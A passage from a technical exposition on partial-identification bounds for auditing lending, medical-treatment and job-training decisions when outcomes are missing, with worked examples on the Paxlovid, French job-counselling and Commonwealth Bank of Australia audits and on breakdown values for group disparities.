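| Precision | 0.20 to 0.333 | 0.134 to 0.443 | 0.193 to 0.344 |
| Recall | 0.571 to 0.741 | 0.455 to 0.832 | 0.560 to 0.750 |

The last column shows the results for a hypothetical lender with the same rates and a hundred times as many applicants. Its intervals are only slightly wider than the estimated ranges. With 1,000 applicants, the interval for recall is more than twice as wide as the estimated range.

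Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that the Imbens–Manski interval can fail when the range is very narrow and the estimated upper bound can fall below the estimated lower one, and he proposed alternatives. Under nonparametric outcome bounds, the estimated width of the range for precision is the average of φ_u among flagged applicants times the gap between the two multiples. The estimated bounds therefore cross only if that average is negative, which is unlikely unless there are very few recorded defaults.

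Sampling error also affects breakdown values, and ignoring it can make a conclusion look much more secure than it is. The claim that the rule catches at least half of group A's would-be defaulters held for an upper Γ of up to 3.5, but that calculation treated the observed default rates as exact. If the lender instead requires the lowest recall to be at least 1.645 standard errors above 0.5, the claim holds only up to about 1.3. With 10,000 applicants and the same rates, it would hold up to about 2.7.

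None of these intervals accounts for a wrong choice of Γ, so their 95% coverage holds only if the unseen rates lie within the assumed multiples.

### More general estimators

Other researchers have built similar estimators for wider classes of partially identified quantities, and some of their methods would help a lender whose assumptions don't fit the simple multiples.

A lender may want to impose several limits at once, such as multiples of the funded rate together with limits from random assignment. Ben-Michael (2025), in *Partial identification via conditional linear programs*, covers cases where the analyst solves a separate linear program for each record and averages the solutions. One of the paper's two estimators solves each program with the estimated limits and uses the solver's output to correct for errors in those limits. The other adds a small penalty that smooths the programs'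 solutions but introduces a slight approximation error. Both are asymptotically normal under stated conditions, so both have ordinary confidence intervals.

Recall doesn't fit this framework directly, because its denominator depends on the outcomes of all the records. For a yes-or-no rule, though, a and b are each averages of solutions for separate records, so the lender could estimate both this way and apply the delta method.

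Another approach is to make the bounds valid even when the outcome model is wrong. Ji, Lei and Spector (2024) take this approach in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects*. They simulate an experiment that records outcomes for only some participants, as when researchers see wages only for people who have jobs. The plug-in bound performed very well when the outcome model was correct. When the model wrongly assumed that outcomes were equally variable for everyone, the bound could be too loose or too tight, depending on how the variability differed between participants.

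Their alternative uses duality. The problem of finding the smallest value that fits the data has a companion problem, its dual, and every candidate solution to the dual gives a number at or below that smallest value. Ji and colleagues choose a candidate using half of the data and any model, then estimate its value on the other half and subtract a margin for sampling error (1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence). A poor model makes the lower bound loose, but the bound is still valid. If the model's errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the bound is as good in large samples as one based on the true model.

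This guarantee holds in randomised experiments, where the researchers know each person's chance of treatment. The lender's corrected values have a similar property. If the lender knew π₁(x) exactly, the product of errors would be zero however bad its default model was. But a lender would normally know π₁(x) only if it had funded people by lottery, in which case no hidden factor could influence who got the money. Outcomes would then be missing at random, except for those of applicants who turned down their loans, and the lender would have much less need for bounds.

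An auditor may also want to know whether a different rule could do better than the current one. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of achievable combinations of error in each of two groups and unfairness between them that no rule can improve on in one respect without doing worse in another. The question matters in American employment law, where a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's interests with less discriminatory impact.

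If outcomes are missing at random, the data determine the frontier, and Liu and colleagues provide a corrected estimator, confidence sets and a test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. With no assumption about the missing outcomes, they work out which frontiers the data allow, measuring error by misclassification and unfairness by the gap between the two groups' rates of receiving the decision. If the current rule can't be on any of those frontiers, they construct one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their results don't cover intermediate assumptions, such as that the default rate among applicants with missing outcomes is between one and two times the rate among funded applicants.

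## Bounds when the decision itself changes the outcome

When a loan officer refuses an applicant, the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. A doctor who treats a patient may change the outcome itself. If the patient survives, nobody can tell whether the drug saved them or they would have lived anyway. An auditor therefore cannot determine from patient records, even complete ones, whether a scarce treatment reaches the people who need it.

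Researchers use potential outcomes to describe the problem. Each patient has an outcome without treatment, Y(0), and an outcome with it, Y(1), and the record can contain only one of them. Let T = 1 for patients whom doctors treated, and let an outcome of 1 mean death. The patients in need are those who would die untreated, Y(0) = 1, and the auditor wants to know what share of them got the treatment, P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 1). This is the recall of the doctors' decisions, with the patients in need as the positive class.

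### Using outcomes from before the treatment existed

Patients who fell ill before a new drug was released all went without it. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, use those patients' outcomes to estimate how many later patients would have died untreated. Suppose the estimate is 90 out of 100, and doctors treated 50 of the 100. At most 10 of the 50 would have survived without the drug, so at least 40 needed it. The treatment rate among patients who needed the drug is therefore between 40/90 and 50/90, or 0.444 and 0.556. These bounds hold however the doctors chose whom to treat, even if they used information missing from the records.

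If q is the share of patients who would die untreated and e is the share whom doctors treated, the general form is

$$\frac{\max\{0,\ e+q-1\}}{q} \;\le\; P(T=1\mid Y(0)=1) \;\le\; \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{e}{q}\Big\}$$

The range is narrow if nearly all patients are in need, or if the number treated, or the number left untreated, is small compared with the number in need. If 30 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treated only 3, for example, it runs from 0 to 0.10. If they treated 30, the treated patients could be exactly the ones in need or could include none of them, so the range runs from 0 to 1. Recorded characteristics can narrow it. Suppose that 30 of the patients are frail:

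| | Patients | Would die untreated | Treated | In need and treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 30 | 27 | 24 | 21 to 24 |
| Not frail | 70 | 3 | 6 | 0 to 3 |
| Sum of the two rows | 100 | 30 | 30 | 21 to 27 |
| Ignoring frailty | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0 to 30 |

Only 3 frail patients would survive untreated, so at least 21 of the 24 treated were in need. Only 3 of the other patients were in need, so at least 3 of the 6 treated would have survived untreated. The treatment rate among those in need is therefore between 0.70 and 0.90. The upper bound fell because more frail patients needed treatment than received it, while the reverse was true of the others. It would not have fallen if we had split patients by a characteristic for which need exceeded treatment in both groups.

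Byun and colleagues' theorem does this for every record x. With q(x) for the death rate among earlier patients with that record, and e(x) for the treatment rate among later ones,

$$E\Big[\max\Big\{0,\tfrac{e(X)+q(X)-1}{q(X)}\Big\}\Big] \le P(T=1\mid Y(0)=1) \le E\Big[\min\Big\{1,\tfrac{e(X)}{q(X)}\Big\}\Big]$$

where both averages are over the earlier patients who died. The theorem puts no limit on hidden factors in the doctors' decisions, but it does need the two periods to be alike in two ways:

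- **Stable baseline risk.** Patients with the same record would die untreated at the same rate in both periods.
- **Stable covariates among the needy.** Within each group that the auditor compares, the patients who would die untreated have the same mix of ages, illnesses and other recorded characteristics in both periods.

Together these assumptions require the mix of records among all patients to be the same in both periods, provided q(x) is never zero. This is because the mix among patients in need is the mix among all patients weighted by q(x), and q(x) is assumed not to change. An auditor can check this by comparing the recorded characteristics of earlier and later patients. If they differ, stable baseline risk is still enough for a valid range. For the upper bound, the auditor adds up the smaller of e(x) and q(x) over the later patients and divides by the sum of q(x), as the table did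 with counts. The lower bound uses max{0, e(x) + q(x) − 1} in place of the smaller of e(x) and q(x).

The theorem also doesn't need outcomes from the later period, which might take years to appear. If the hospital did record deaths among the later untreated patients, stable baseline risk would give an exact answer. In the first example, if 45 of the 50 untreated patients died, the other 45 of the 90 in need must have been among the treated, and the rate is 0.50. But if the disease had become milder, so that only 60 of the 100 would die untreated, and 30 of the 50 untreated patients died, the same calculation would give 90 − 30 = 60 people in need among 50 treated patients. This is impossible, so the hospital could tell that the assumption was wrong. A smaller change in risk could give a wrong but plausible answer.

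### Estimating an average of a minimum

To estimate these bounds, the auditor needs three models: the death rate among earlier patients, the treatment rate among later ones, and the chance that a patient with a given record belongs to the earlier period. With the third model, the auditor can rewrite an average over earlier deaths as an average over everyone. Byun and colleagues fit all three by logistic regression, with five-fold cross-fitting and correction terms like those for the lender's bounds.

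The minimum and maximum inside the averages make the estimated range too narrow, as they did with the limits from several loan officers. If e(x) and q(x) are both 0.20 for some record, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.25, the smaller estimate is 0.175 on average.

This error arises only for records where the two terms are nearly equal. The margin condition limits how common such records are. If Δ(X) is the gap between the two terms, it requires that

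$$P\big(\Delta(X)\le t\big) \le C\,t^{\alpha}$$

for some constant C and some α above zero. If the models are off by about ε, the estimator can pick the wrong term only where the gap is about ε or less. That happens for a share of patients proportional to ε^α, and each wrong pick costs about ε, so the total error is proportional to ε^(1+α). With α = 1 and models that are off by 0.1, the error is about 0.01. That is the same size as the product of two model errors in the corrected estimates for the lender, so models that converge faster than n^(−1/4) are again accurate enough for ordinary confidence intervals.

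Byun and colleagues adapt the condition from *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023), where each bound is the highest or lowest of eight expressions. They assume it holds without trying to verify it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, argues that α = 1 is reasonable when the gap varies continuously across people. If there are finitely many kinds of record and none has an exact tie, the condition holds for any α. An auditor can make near ties rarer by using coarser records, but this discards information and may widen the bounds (*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, 2025).

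Another option is to average each term separately and then take the smaller average. This needs no margin condition, but in the example with frail patients it gives the range 0 to 1, so recording frailty no longer narrows the bounds.

Byun and colleagues tested their estimator on synthetic data with a known treatment rate, in 100 trials with samples of 4,000 to 20,000. The corrected bounds contained the true rate considerably more often than plug-in bounds did.

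### Limiting the influence of hidden factors

If the range is too wide, the auditor can add a limit on how much hidden factors influenced treatment. Rambachan and colleagues limit the unseen outcome rate, whereas Byun and colleagues limit the doctors' decisions:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} \le \frac{P(T=1\mid Y(0)=0,\ X)}{P(T=1\mid Y(0)=1,\ X)} \le \gamma$$

With γ = 1.1, patients who would survive untreated are at most 10% more likely to get the drug than patients with the same record who would die, and the reverse is also true. The overall treatment rate e(x) is an average of the rates for these two kinds of patient, weighted by 1 − q(x) and q(x). Solving for the rate among those in need gives

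$$\frac{e(x)}{q(x)+\gamma\,(1-q(x))} \;\le\; P(T=1\mid Y(0)=1,\ X=x) \;\le\; \frac{e(x)}{q(x)+(1-q(x))/\gamma}$$

If γ = 1, both ends of the range equal e(x). If death is rare, the range is approximately e(x)/γ to γe(x), and q(x) has little effect on it. For each record, the final bounds use the tighter of this limit and the one from the theorem.

### The Paxlovid audit

Paxlovid is an antiviral pill for COVID-19 that US regulators authorised in December 2021 for patients at high risk. Byun and colleagues audited who received it, using the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a database of health records from 76 American sites. They selected outpatients who met the eligibility rules, took no conflicting medicines and came from sites that treated at least 10% of patients. This left 87,584 patients from before the drug was available and 77,412 from after. The recorded characteristics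 were age and current or past diabetes, obesity, heart failure, chronic lung disease, peripheral vascular disease and heart attack.

Without a limit on hidden factors, the bounds ran from 0 to 1. Among White patients, 12.7% received Paxlovid, and 1.2% of the earlier patients had died. At those rates, doctors would treat 127 of 1,000 patients, and 12 of the 1,000 would die if no one were treated. The 127 could include all 12 of them or none.

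With a limit, the ranges for Black and White patients did not overlap for γ up to 1.11, and those for Black and Asian patients did not overlap for γ up to 1.21. In both comparisons, the treatment rate for Black patients who would die untreated was the lower one. A rough version of the calculation treats each group as if all its members had the same record:

| Group | Treated | Died before Paxlovid | Treatment rate among those in need, γ = 1.11 |
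|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% to 14.1% |
| Black | 8.1% | 1.7% | 7.3% to 9.0% |
| Asian | 15.7% | 1.0% | 14.1% to 17.4% |

In this version, the ranges for Black and White patients meet at γ = 1.26, and those for Black and Asian patients meet at γ = 1.40. The published limits are lower because Byun and colleagues average over the records of patients who died and include a margin for sampling error.

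The gap in overall treatment also appears outside this cohort. *Effect of nirmatrelvir/ritonavir (Paxlovid) on hospitalization among adults with COVID-19* (Bhatia, Preiss and colleagues, 2025) cites a large study in which the treatment rate between April and July 2022 was 35.8% lower for Black patients than for White patients. In the table above, it is 37% lower.

### Whether the untreated death rate stayed the same

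The later patients had their first diagnosis visits between 22 December 2021 and 31 May 2023, when Omicron variants were dominant. The earlier patients fell ill before Paxlovid existed, mostly with Delta or older variants. Omicron was less deadly, though not by the same amount everywhere. *Severity of the Omicron SARS‐CoV‐2 variant compared with the previous lineages*, a systematic review, reports a cohort in which the risk of death was 67% lower with Omicron than with Delta, after adjustment for vaccination, age and health. In *Estimates of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 Subvariant Severity in New England*, the first Omicron wave was about as deadly as Delta after a similar adjustment, and only the later BA.2 subvariant was milder, with about half the odds of death.

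N3C's own data also suggest that baseline risk fell. Bhatia and colleagues estimate that 0.3% of eligible patients would have died within 28 days without Paxlovid between April 2022 and July 2023, compared with earlier death rates of 1.0% to 1.7% in the audit. The two studies had different eligibility rules, but the fall is too large to describe baseline risk as stable over the period.

An error in the assumed death rate would be a serious problem for the bounds without γ. If the true death rate were a quarter of the assumed one, the computed upper bound e(x)/q(x) would be a quarter of its correct value. The same error makes almost no difference to the bounds with γ, because death was so rare. Dividing every death rate in the table by four moves the ends of the ranges by less than 0.02 percentage points.

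The earlier deaths also determine which records the audit averages over, so a change in how risk varies between patients matters more here than a change in its overall level. *Mortality Risk Among Patients Hospitalized Primarily for COVID-19*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimates that the adjusted risk of dying in hospital between April and June 2022 was 0.17 times the risk during the Delta period for people aged 18 to 34, but 0.31 times for those aged 80 or over. Later patients in need were therefore probably older than the earlier patients who died. Doctors prescribed Paxlovid more often to older patients, so the audit may understate the treatment rate among those in need. This would distort the comparison between groups only if the ages shifted by different amounts in each.

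Vaccination raises a similar problem, since far more of the later patients had been able to get vaccinated. Vaccination status is also missing from the recorded characteristics, so it could be one of the hidden factors that γ is meant to cover.

### How much a margin of 1.11 over 1.09 is worth

Byun and colleagues used diabetes as a benchmark to judge whether 1.11 is a large value for γ. They trained a model to predict treatment, then compared each patient's predicted chance of treatment with and without diabetes. The largest ratio was 1.09. They conclude that the gap between Black and White patients is real unless some hidden factor influences treatment more than diabetes does.

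Such factors are easy to find. At nine N3C sites with reliable vaccination data, Bhatia and colleagues found that 29.1% of vaccinated patients received Paxlovid, compared with 14.1% of unvaccinated patients. The ratio, 2.06, isn't adjusted for age or health, but it is far above 1.09.

However, the benchmark compares patients with and without a condition, while γ compares patients who would survive untreated with those who would die. Vaccination predicts death only imperfectly, so leaving it out distorts γ by much less than a factor of 2.06. About 72% of the patients at those nine sites were vaccinated. If vaccination halved the risk of death, about 56% of the patients who would die untreated would be vaccinated. At the rates above, doctors would treat 22.5% of those patients and 24.9% of the others, a ratio of 1.11. If vaccination cut the risk by two thirds, the ratio would be 1.19. The distortion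 from leaving out vaccination alone could therefore plausibly reach or exceed the published limit.

That still might not close the gap. At γ = 1.11, the ranges meet only if hidden factors worked in opposite directions in the two groups, with doctors favouring White patients who would survive untreated and Black patients who would die untreated. A hidden factor that affected only White patients would need a ratio of about 1.23 (1.11 × 1.11) to close the gap. Vaccination probably worked in the same direction in both groups, so its effects would largely cancel in the comparison. The gap is therefore more secure than the narrow margin over diabetes suggests, at least against hidden factors of this kind.

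Adjusting for more variables can make the gap in prescriptions disappear without showing that patients with equal need got equal treatment. Bromley-Dulfano and Barnett (2025), in *Racial Inequities and Access to COVID-19 Treatment*, studied 201,964 patients who tested positive in one New England health system. Black patients were 10.8 percentage points less likely than White patients to get a prescription for an antiviral pill. The gap was 5.5 points after they adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and possible conflicts with the drug, and 3.3 points after they also adjusted for vaccination, insurance, language and date. When they added the type of visit, the type of test and the clinic, it was 0.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

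Some patients go without the drug because their clinic prescribes it less often, but attending that clinic doesn't make them less likely to die. A gap caused by clinics still counts as a gap under Byun and colleagues' definition. The clinic would undermine the audit only if patients with the same record also had different risks of death depending on which clinic they attended.

### People whom a programme would help

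The positive class in the Paxlovid audit depends only on what would happen without treatment, so it includes patients who would die even with the drug. Byun and colleagues considered restricting it to patients whom the drug would save, but bounding the resulting rate would need substantially stronger assumptions. For a job-training programme, though, the natural positive class is the people it would help.

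*Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) studies decisions that change the outcome. An outcome of 1 here means something good, such as having a job. Responders are people who would get a job only with the programme, anti-responders would get one only without it, and for non-responders it makes no difference. A policy's true positive rate is the share of responders it gives a place. The paper assumes that the data come from a randomised trial, or that the records contain everything that affected both treatment and outcome, so hidden factors are not the problem here.

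Even a perfect trial cannot identify the responders. Kallus gives the example of an online experiment in which the click rate is 50% under both the old and the new version of a page. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking.

The same difficulty affects wider fairness criteria. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) requires decisions to be independent of group membership among people with the same pair of potential outcomes. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) proves that, in general, one cannot determine whether a policy meets this requirement, even with unlimited data.

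Kallus and Zhou first assume monotone response, meaning that the programme never costs anyone a job. The average effect for people with a given record is then exactly the share of responders among them. Suppose a policy would give training to 400 of 1,000 job seekers, and a trial has measured employment with and without training for people like those it selects and those it passes over:

| | People | Employed without training | Employed with training | Responders if nobody is harmed |
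|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 400 | 35% | 50% | 60 |
| Not selected | 600 | 40% | 45% | 30 |

The true positive rate is 60/90, or 0.667. If training does cost some people a job, there must be more than 90 responders, because the net gain in employment is fixed. Kallus and Zhou let the share of anti-responders among people with any given record be as high as B. With B = 0.05, there could be up to 20 more responders among the selected and up to 30 more among the others. The true positive rate is lowest, at 60/120 = 0.50, if all 30 extra responders are among those not selected, and highest, at 80/110 = 0.727, if all 20 are among the selected. The lender's recall is bounded in the same way, with unseen defaulters in place of unseen responders.

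With no limit on B, only the trial's employment rates limit the share of anti-responders. Up to 35% of the selected could be anti-responders, because 35% have a job without training. Up to 40% of the others could be. The range is then 60/330 to 200/230, or 0.182 to 0.870.

The true negative rate is the share of non-responders whom the policy does not select. Like the true positive rate, it falls when there are more responders among the people not selected and rises when there are more among those selected. Kallus and Zhou prove that both rates can reach their lower bounds at the same time, and that the same is true of their upper bounds.

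This makes a robust ROC curve easy to draw. An ordinary ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the policy's cut-off changes. The robust version is the area between two curves, one through the lower bounds at each cut-off and one through the upper bounds. A single mix of responders may not produce the whole of either curve, because the mix that gives the lowest rates at one cut-off may not give the lowest rates at another. Kallus and Zhou also plot one group's true positive rate against another group's false positive rate. These cross-group curves show whether a ranking puts people from one group who would not benefit ahead of people from another who would.

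Kallus and Zhou applied the method to a large French trial that randomly assigned job seekers to counselling programmes. The comparison between a publicly run programme and no programme covered about 7,950 people, of whom 3,385 were assigned to the programme. The average gain in employment was only 2.3 percentage points. They predicted each person's gain with a model fitted on half the data, calculated the bounds on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

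The ranges for the true positive rate were wide because there were few responders. Differences in that rate by nationality and gender were small or absent, although true negative rates may have differed. The difference by age was clearer, as responders over 26 were up to 10 points less likely to get a place than younger ones. The cross-group curves showed the same pattern. The ranking was more likely to put a younger person who would not benefit above an older one who would than to put an older person who would not benefit above a younger one who would.

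Data can refute monotone response, although, as Kallus and Zhou note, no data can confirm it. If training lowers average employment among people with a particular record, at least some of them must be out of work because of it. For instance, an effect of −4 percentage points in a tenth of the population means that the programme harms at least 0.4% of the population. Kallus later applied this reasoning to the same French trial and found that, for the change from standard benefits to the public programme, the lower bound on the share harmed was above zero, as was the lower end of its confidence interval. Monotone response is therefore false for this programme, and an audit of the programme should rely on the ranges with B above zero.

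## Testing whether a disparity between groups survives the missing outcomes

Byun and colleagues tested the gap in Paxlovid treatment by bounding the treatment rate in each racial group and loosening their limit γ until the ranges met. A lender that knows each applicant's group can test a gap in recall, precision or the false positive rate in the same way:

1. Choose a measure and a set of limits that one number can loosen, such as unseen default rates between 1 and Γ times the funded rate.
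2. Calculate the range of the measure in each group.
3. Subtract opposite ends. A's lowest value minus B's highest is the smallest possible gap, and A's highest minus B's lowest is the largest.
4. Raise Γ until the smallest possible gap falls to zero. That Γ is the breakdown value.
5. Report the breakdown value, along with the range of the gap at several values of Γ.

In the loan example, the funded-only audit found equal recall in the two groups, while missing at random put A's recall 13 points above B's. To see how much confounding that gap can withstand, we keep the lower Γ at 1. The earlier formulas for the two ends of the recall range then give

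$$\text{A's lowest recall} = \frac{60}{85+10\Gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{B's highest recall} = \frac{20+20\Gamma}{60+20\Gamma}$$

| Upper Γ | A's lowest recall | B's highest recall | Range of the gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.132 |
| 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.556 | 0.044 to 0.239 |
| 1.79 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0 to 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.600 | −0.029 to 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.667 | −0.145 to 0.436 |

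Setting the two formulas equal gives 2Γ² + 7Γ − 19 = 0, so the breakdown value is 1.79. If the lender can justify an upper limit of 1.5 on Γ, the rule catches a larger share of would-be defaulters in A than in B, by at least 4 points. If the lowest limit it can justify is 2, the sign of the gap is unknown.

At the breakdown value, Γ = 1.79, recall is equal only if unfunded flagged applicants default at 20% in A and 36% in B, and unfunded unflagged applicants default at 9% in A and 5% in B. Loan officers would need private information that helped them identify risky people among B's flagged applicants and A's unflagged ones, but was useless for everyone else. Anyone who denies the gap has to argue for something like this pattern, or for multiples larger than 1.79.

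If the auditor doubts that refused applicants are at least as risky as their files suggest, and so allows multiples from 1/Γ to Γ, the breakdown value falls to 1.34.

The lender may also have reason to trust its records more for one group than for the other. If A's outcomes were missing at random, the gap would survive an upper Γ as high as 2.43 in B. If B's were missing at random, it would survive an upper Γ as high as 3.5 in A. Econometricians call the full set of such limiting pairs of upper Γ values a breakdown frontier.

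Other measures can have very different breakdown values on the same data. The gap in false positive rates, 0.265 in A against 0.174 in B under missing at random, survives until Γ reaches 3.33. This gap is more robust because most applicants would repay, so moderate changes in the number of unseen defaulters barely affect the number of repayers. Precision is 0.20 in both groups at Γ = 1, so there is no gap to test, and the range of the difference contains zero at every larger Γ.

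### Overlapping ranges do not show equality

At Γ = 2 the two groups' ranges for recall overlap, and the gap in recall could be anything from −0.029 to 0.320. The data and the assumption allow both equal recall and a gap of 32 percentage points, so the overlap does not show that the disparity has gone.

Raising Γ can never help to show equality, because the range at a larger Γ contains the ranges at all smaller ones. Every range in the table includes the gap of 0.132, so no upper Γ could support a claim that the two recalls are within 5 points of each other. If a lender picks a large Γ and reports "no disparity found", that result shows only that the assumption was too weak to detect a disparity.

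To show that two groups are nearly equal, the lender needs the whole range of the gap to lie within some tolerance. Valdrighi and colleagues give conditions of this kind for a decision-maker that fills in each missing outcome with a model's prediction. For a gap in default rates, their result is

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_A\,\varepsilon_A - r_B\,\varepsilon_B)$$

where r is the share of the group that the lender rejected and ε is the average amount by which the model overpredicts default among them. Errors of the same size cancel if the lender rejected the same share of each group. They also show that the true gap is no larger than a tolerance ω if the measured gap and the term in brackets are each no larger than ω/2.

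The invented lender left 40% of each group unfunded. Filling in the missing outcomes at the default rates of funded applicants gives 9.5% default in A and 8.0% in B, a measured gap of 1.5 points. If A's unfunded applicants would default 5 points more often than predicted, and the predictions for B are right, the error in the gap is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points and the true gap is 3.5 points. A tolerance of 4 points would cover this case, since the measured gap and the error are each within 2 points.

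Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to shrink the measured gap may exploit the prediction errors without changing the true gap. They estimate the unseen errors by reweighting the people the lender accepted, assuming that nothing outside the record affected both acceptance and outcome. Their guarantee therefore does not cover cases where a loan officer acted on private information about the applicant's likely outcome.

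### Separate limits and shared limits

Subtracting opposite ends of the two groups' recall ranges gives the narrowest valid range for the gap when the groups consist of different people and the limits apply to each group separately. The four unknowns are the numbers of unseen defaulters among flagged and unflagged applicants in A and in B. They count different people, and nothing in the records or the limits links them. A's recall can therefore be at its lowest while B's is at its highest, or the reverse. This holds even when both groups have the same Γ, because Γ caps the multiple in each group without requiring the multiples to be equal.

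A lender could make the stronger assumption that hidden information worked identically in both groups. Unfunded applicants with the same flag status would then default at the same rate whether they were in A or B, because the funded rates are also the same. Call these rates p for flagged applicants and q for unflagged ones. The odds that the rule flags a would-be defaulter are

$$\text{A: } \frac{20+200p}{25+200q} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{20+100p}{25+300q}$$

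A's numerator is at least as large as B's, and its denominator is no larger, so A's recall is higher at every p and q except when both are zero. The gap therefore has no breakdown value. With multiples between 1 and 2, the gap lies between 0.132 and 0.168, whereas with separate limits it ranged from −0.029 to 0.320.

Between these extremes, the lender could let the multiples differ between groups by a limited amount. If the multiples lie between 1 and 2 and differ between groups by a factor of at most 1.25, the gap is at least 0.086.

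Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds on group differences in an appendix. For positive-class performance, they subtract opposite ends of the two groups' bounds and call the result "non-sharp", because the difference between two ratios is harder to optimise than a single ratio. The result is indeed non-sharp if one confounding function δ(x) applies to everyone and x does not include group, because δ(x) cannot be at its upper limit in one group and its lower limit in the other for the same x. But if x includes group, the two ratios have no unknowns in common, and subtracting opposite ends gives sharp bounds for recall as well.

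They present the same subtraction as exact for overall measures such as mean squared error. Their formula sets δ to opposite limits in the two groups, so it too is exact only if δ can differ by group.

Assuming a shared δ is risky in an audit for discrimination. Officers who hold one group to a harsher standard will refuse safer people from that group than from the other, so δ will differ between groups for the reason the auditor is investigating. The assumption is easier to defend when outcomes are missing because of applicants' own choices, such as taking a competitor's loan, though competitors may also treat the groups differently.

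### Sampling error in the difference

The breakdown value of 1.79 treats the observed default rates as exact. Each end of the gap is a difference between two estimates, and for separate groups the errors are independent, so

$$\text{standard error of the gap} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$$

At Γ = 1.5, the delta method from the section on estimation gives a standard error of 0.069 for A's lowest recall and 0.072 for B's highest. The smallest gap is therefore 0.044 with a standard error of 0.100, which is no evidence of a gap. Even if outcomes are missing at random, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.06 to 0.33.

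The lender can include sampling error in the breakdown value by finding the largest Γ at which the confidence interval for the gap still excludes zero. The next table gives this value, computed with the Imbens–Manski interval, for hypothetical lenders with the same rates but different numbers of applicants.

| Applicants in each group | Breakdown value, recall gap | Breakdown value, false positive rate gap |
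|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None, even at Γ = 1 | 2.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.45 | 2.94 |
| 100,000 | 1.68 | 3.20 |
| Unlimited | 1.79 | 3.33 |

The hypothetical lender has enough recorded repayers (555 per group) to show a gap in the false positive rate, but too few recorded defaults (45 per group) to show one in recall.

Checking whether the two groups' confidence intervals overlap is a weaker test than checking whether the smallest gap is above zero. With 10,000 applicants in each group and Γ = 1.4, the interval for A's recall starts at 0.570 and the interval for B's ends at 0.583, so they overlap. But the smallest gap is 0.061 with a standard error of 0.031, and its one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.009, which is above zero. Comparing the intervals adds the two margins of error, which overstates the uncertainty in the difference.

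For precision and other overall measures, Rambachan and colleagues estimate the gap in one step. They divide each applicant's corrected value by the share of the sample in that applicant's group, reverse the sign for one group, and average over all applicants. For the largest gap, they use the limits that raise the measure in one group and lower it in the other. The standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √n, under the same conditions on the two models as before.

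### The Commonwealth Bank of Australia audit

Rambachan and colleagues apply the procedure to the 372,346 Commonwealth Bank of Australia applications, which date from July 2017 to July 2019. The loans went up to 50,000 Australian dollars, with a median of 10,000, and the median interest rate offered was 14.9% a year. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months, which gives roughly 2,500 recorded defaults in total.

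They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on part of the data to predict default among funded applicants, then audited the resulting score on the rest. They compare applications below and above the median personal income of all applicants to test whether the score is a noisier signal for people with lower incomes. They fix the lower Γ at 1 throughout. The figures below are from the May 2024 version of the paper.

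The main measure is mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment).

| Measure | Below median income | Above median income |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, Γ = 1 | 0.169 | 0.136 |
| Area under the curve, Γ = 1 | 0.616 | 0.603 |
| Area under the curve, Γ = 1.25 | 0.581 to 0.654 | 0.567 to 0.653 |

The error is about 24% larger for lower-income applications, and the two ranges do not overlap until Γ reaches 1.69. Rambachan and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to rule out the disparity must argue that unfunded applications are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same record.

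A Γ above 1.69 would make the disparity uncertain but would not rule it out. The ranges meet at 1.69 only if that multiple applies to higher-income applicants while unfunded lower-income applicants default at about the funded rate. If it applied to both groups, the error would rise in both, and the gap might well remain. The value 1.69 also appears to come from the estimated ends of the ranges, so a breakdown value that allowed for sampling error would be lower.

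The area under the curve, which measures how well the score ranks applicants, shows a slight disparity in the opposite direction, with a higher value for lower-income applicants. The overall value of 0.637 at Γ = 1 is higher than either group's, which is possible because it also compares defaulters in one group with repayers in the other.

Rambachan and colleagues write that any disparity in these curves is "already ruled out" at Γ = 1.25, because the ranges overlap. This is the mistake described above. Subtracting opposite ends of the two ranges gives a difference (lower-income minus higher-income) between −0.072 and 0.087. The data do not establish a disparity at that Γ, but they are consistent with one much larger than the 1.3 points at Γ = 1.

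The choice of Γ also affects who would get a loan. Rambachan and colleagues built a cautious score that estimates the highest default rate allowed at Γ = 2. If the bank funded only the third of applications with the lowest predicted risk, switching from the ordinary score to the cautious one would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications. Of the applications in the fifth risk decile under the ordinary score, 18.7% moved to the lowest three or highest three deciles under the cautious score.

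At Γ = 2, the cautious score estimates μ₁(x) × (1 + π₀(x)), so it raises the predicted risk most for the kinds of applicants the lender seldom funded. For the invented lender, the score would be 0.333 for A's flagged applicants and 0.30 for B's, although flagged borrowers who were funded defaulted equally often in both groups. A lender that adopts such a score out of caution could therefore widen a gap that its earlier decisions created.

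### Two problems with the reported errors

Rambachan and colleagues state that when Γ = 1, both bounds on the mean squared error equal 0.143, the error among funded applications. Even if outcomes are missing at random, the error among all applications can differ from the error among funded ones, because unfunded applicants may have riskier records on average.

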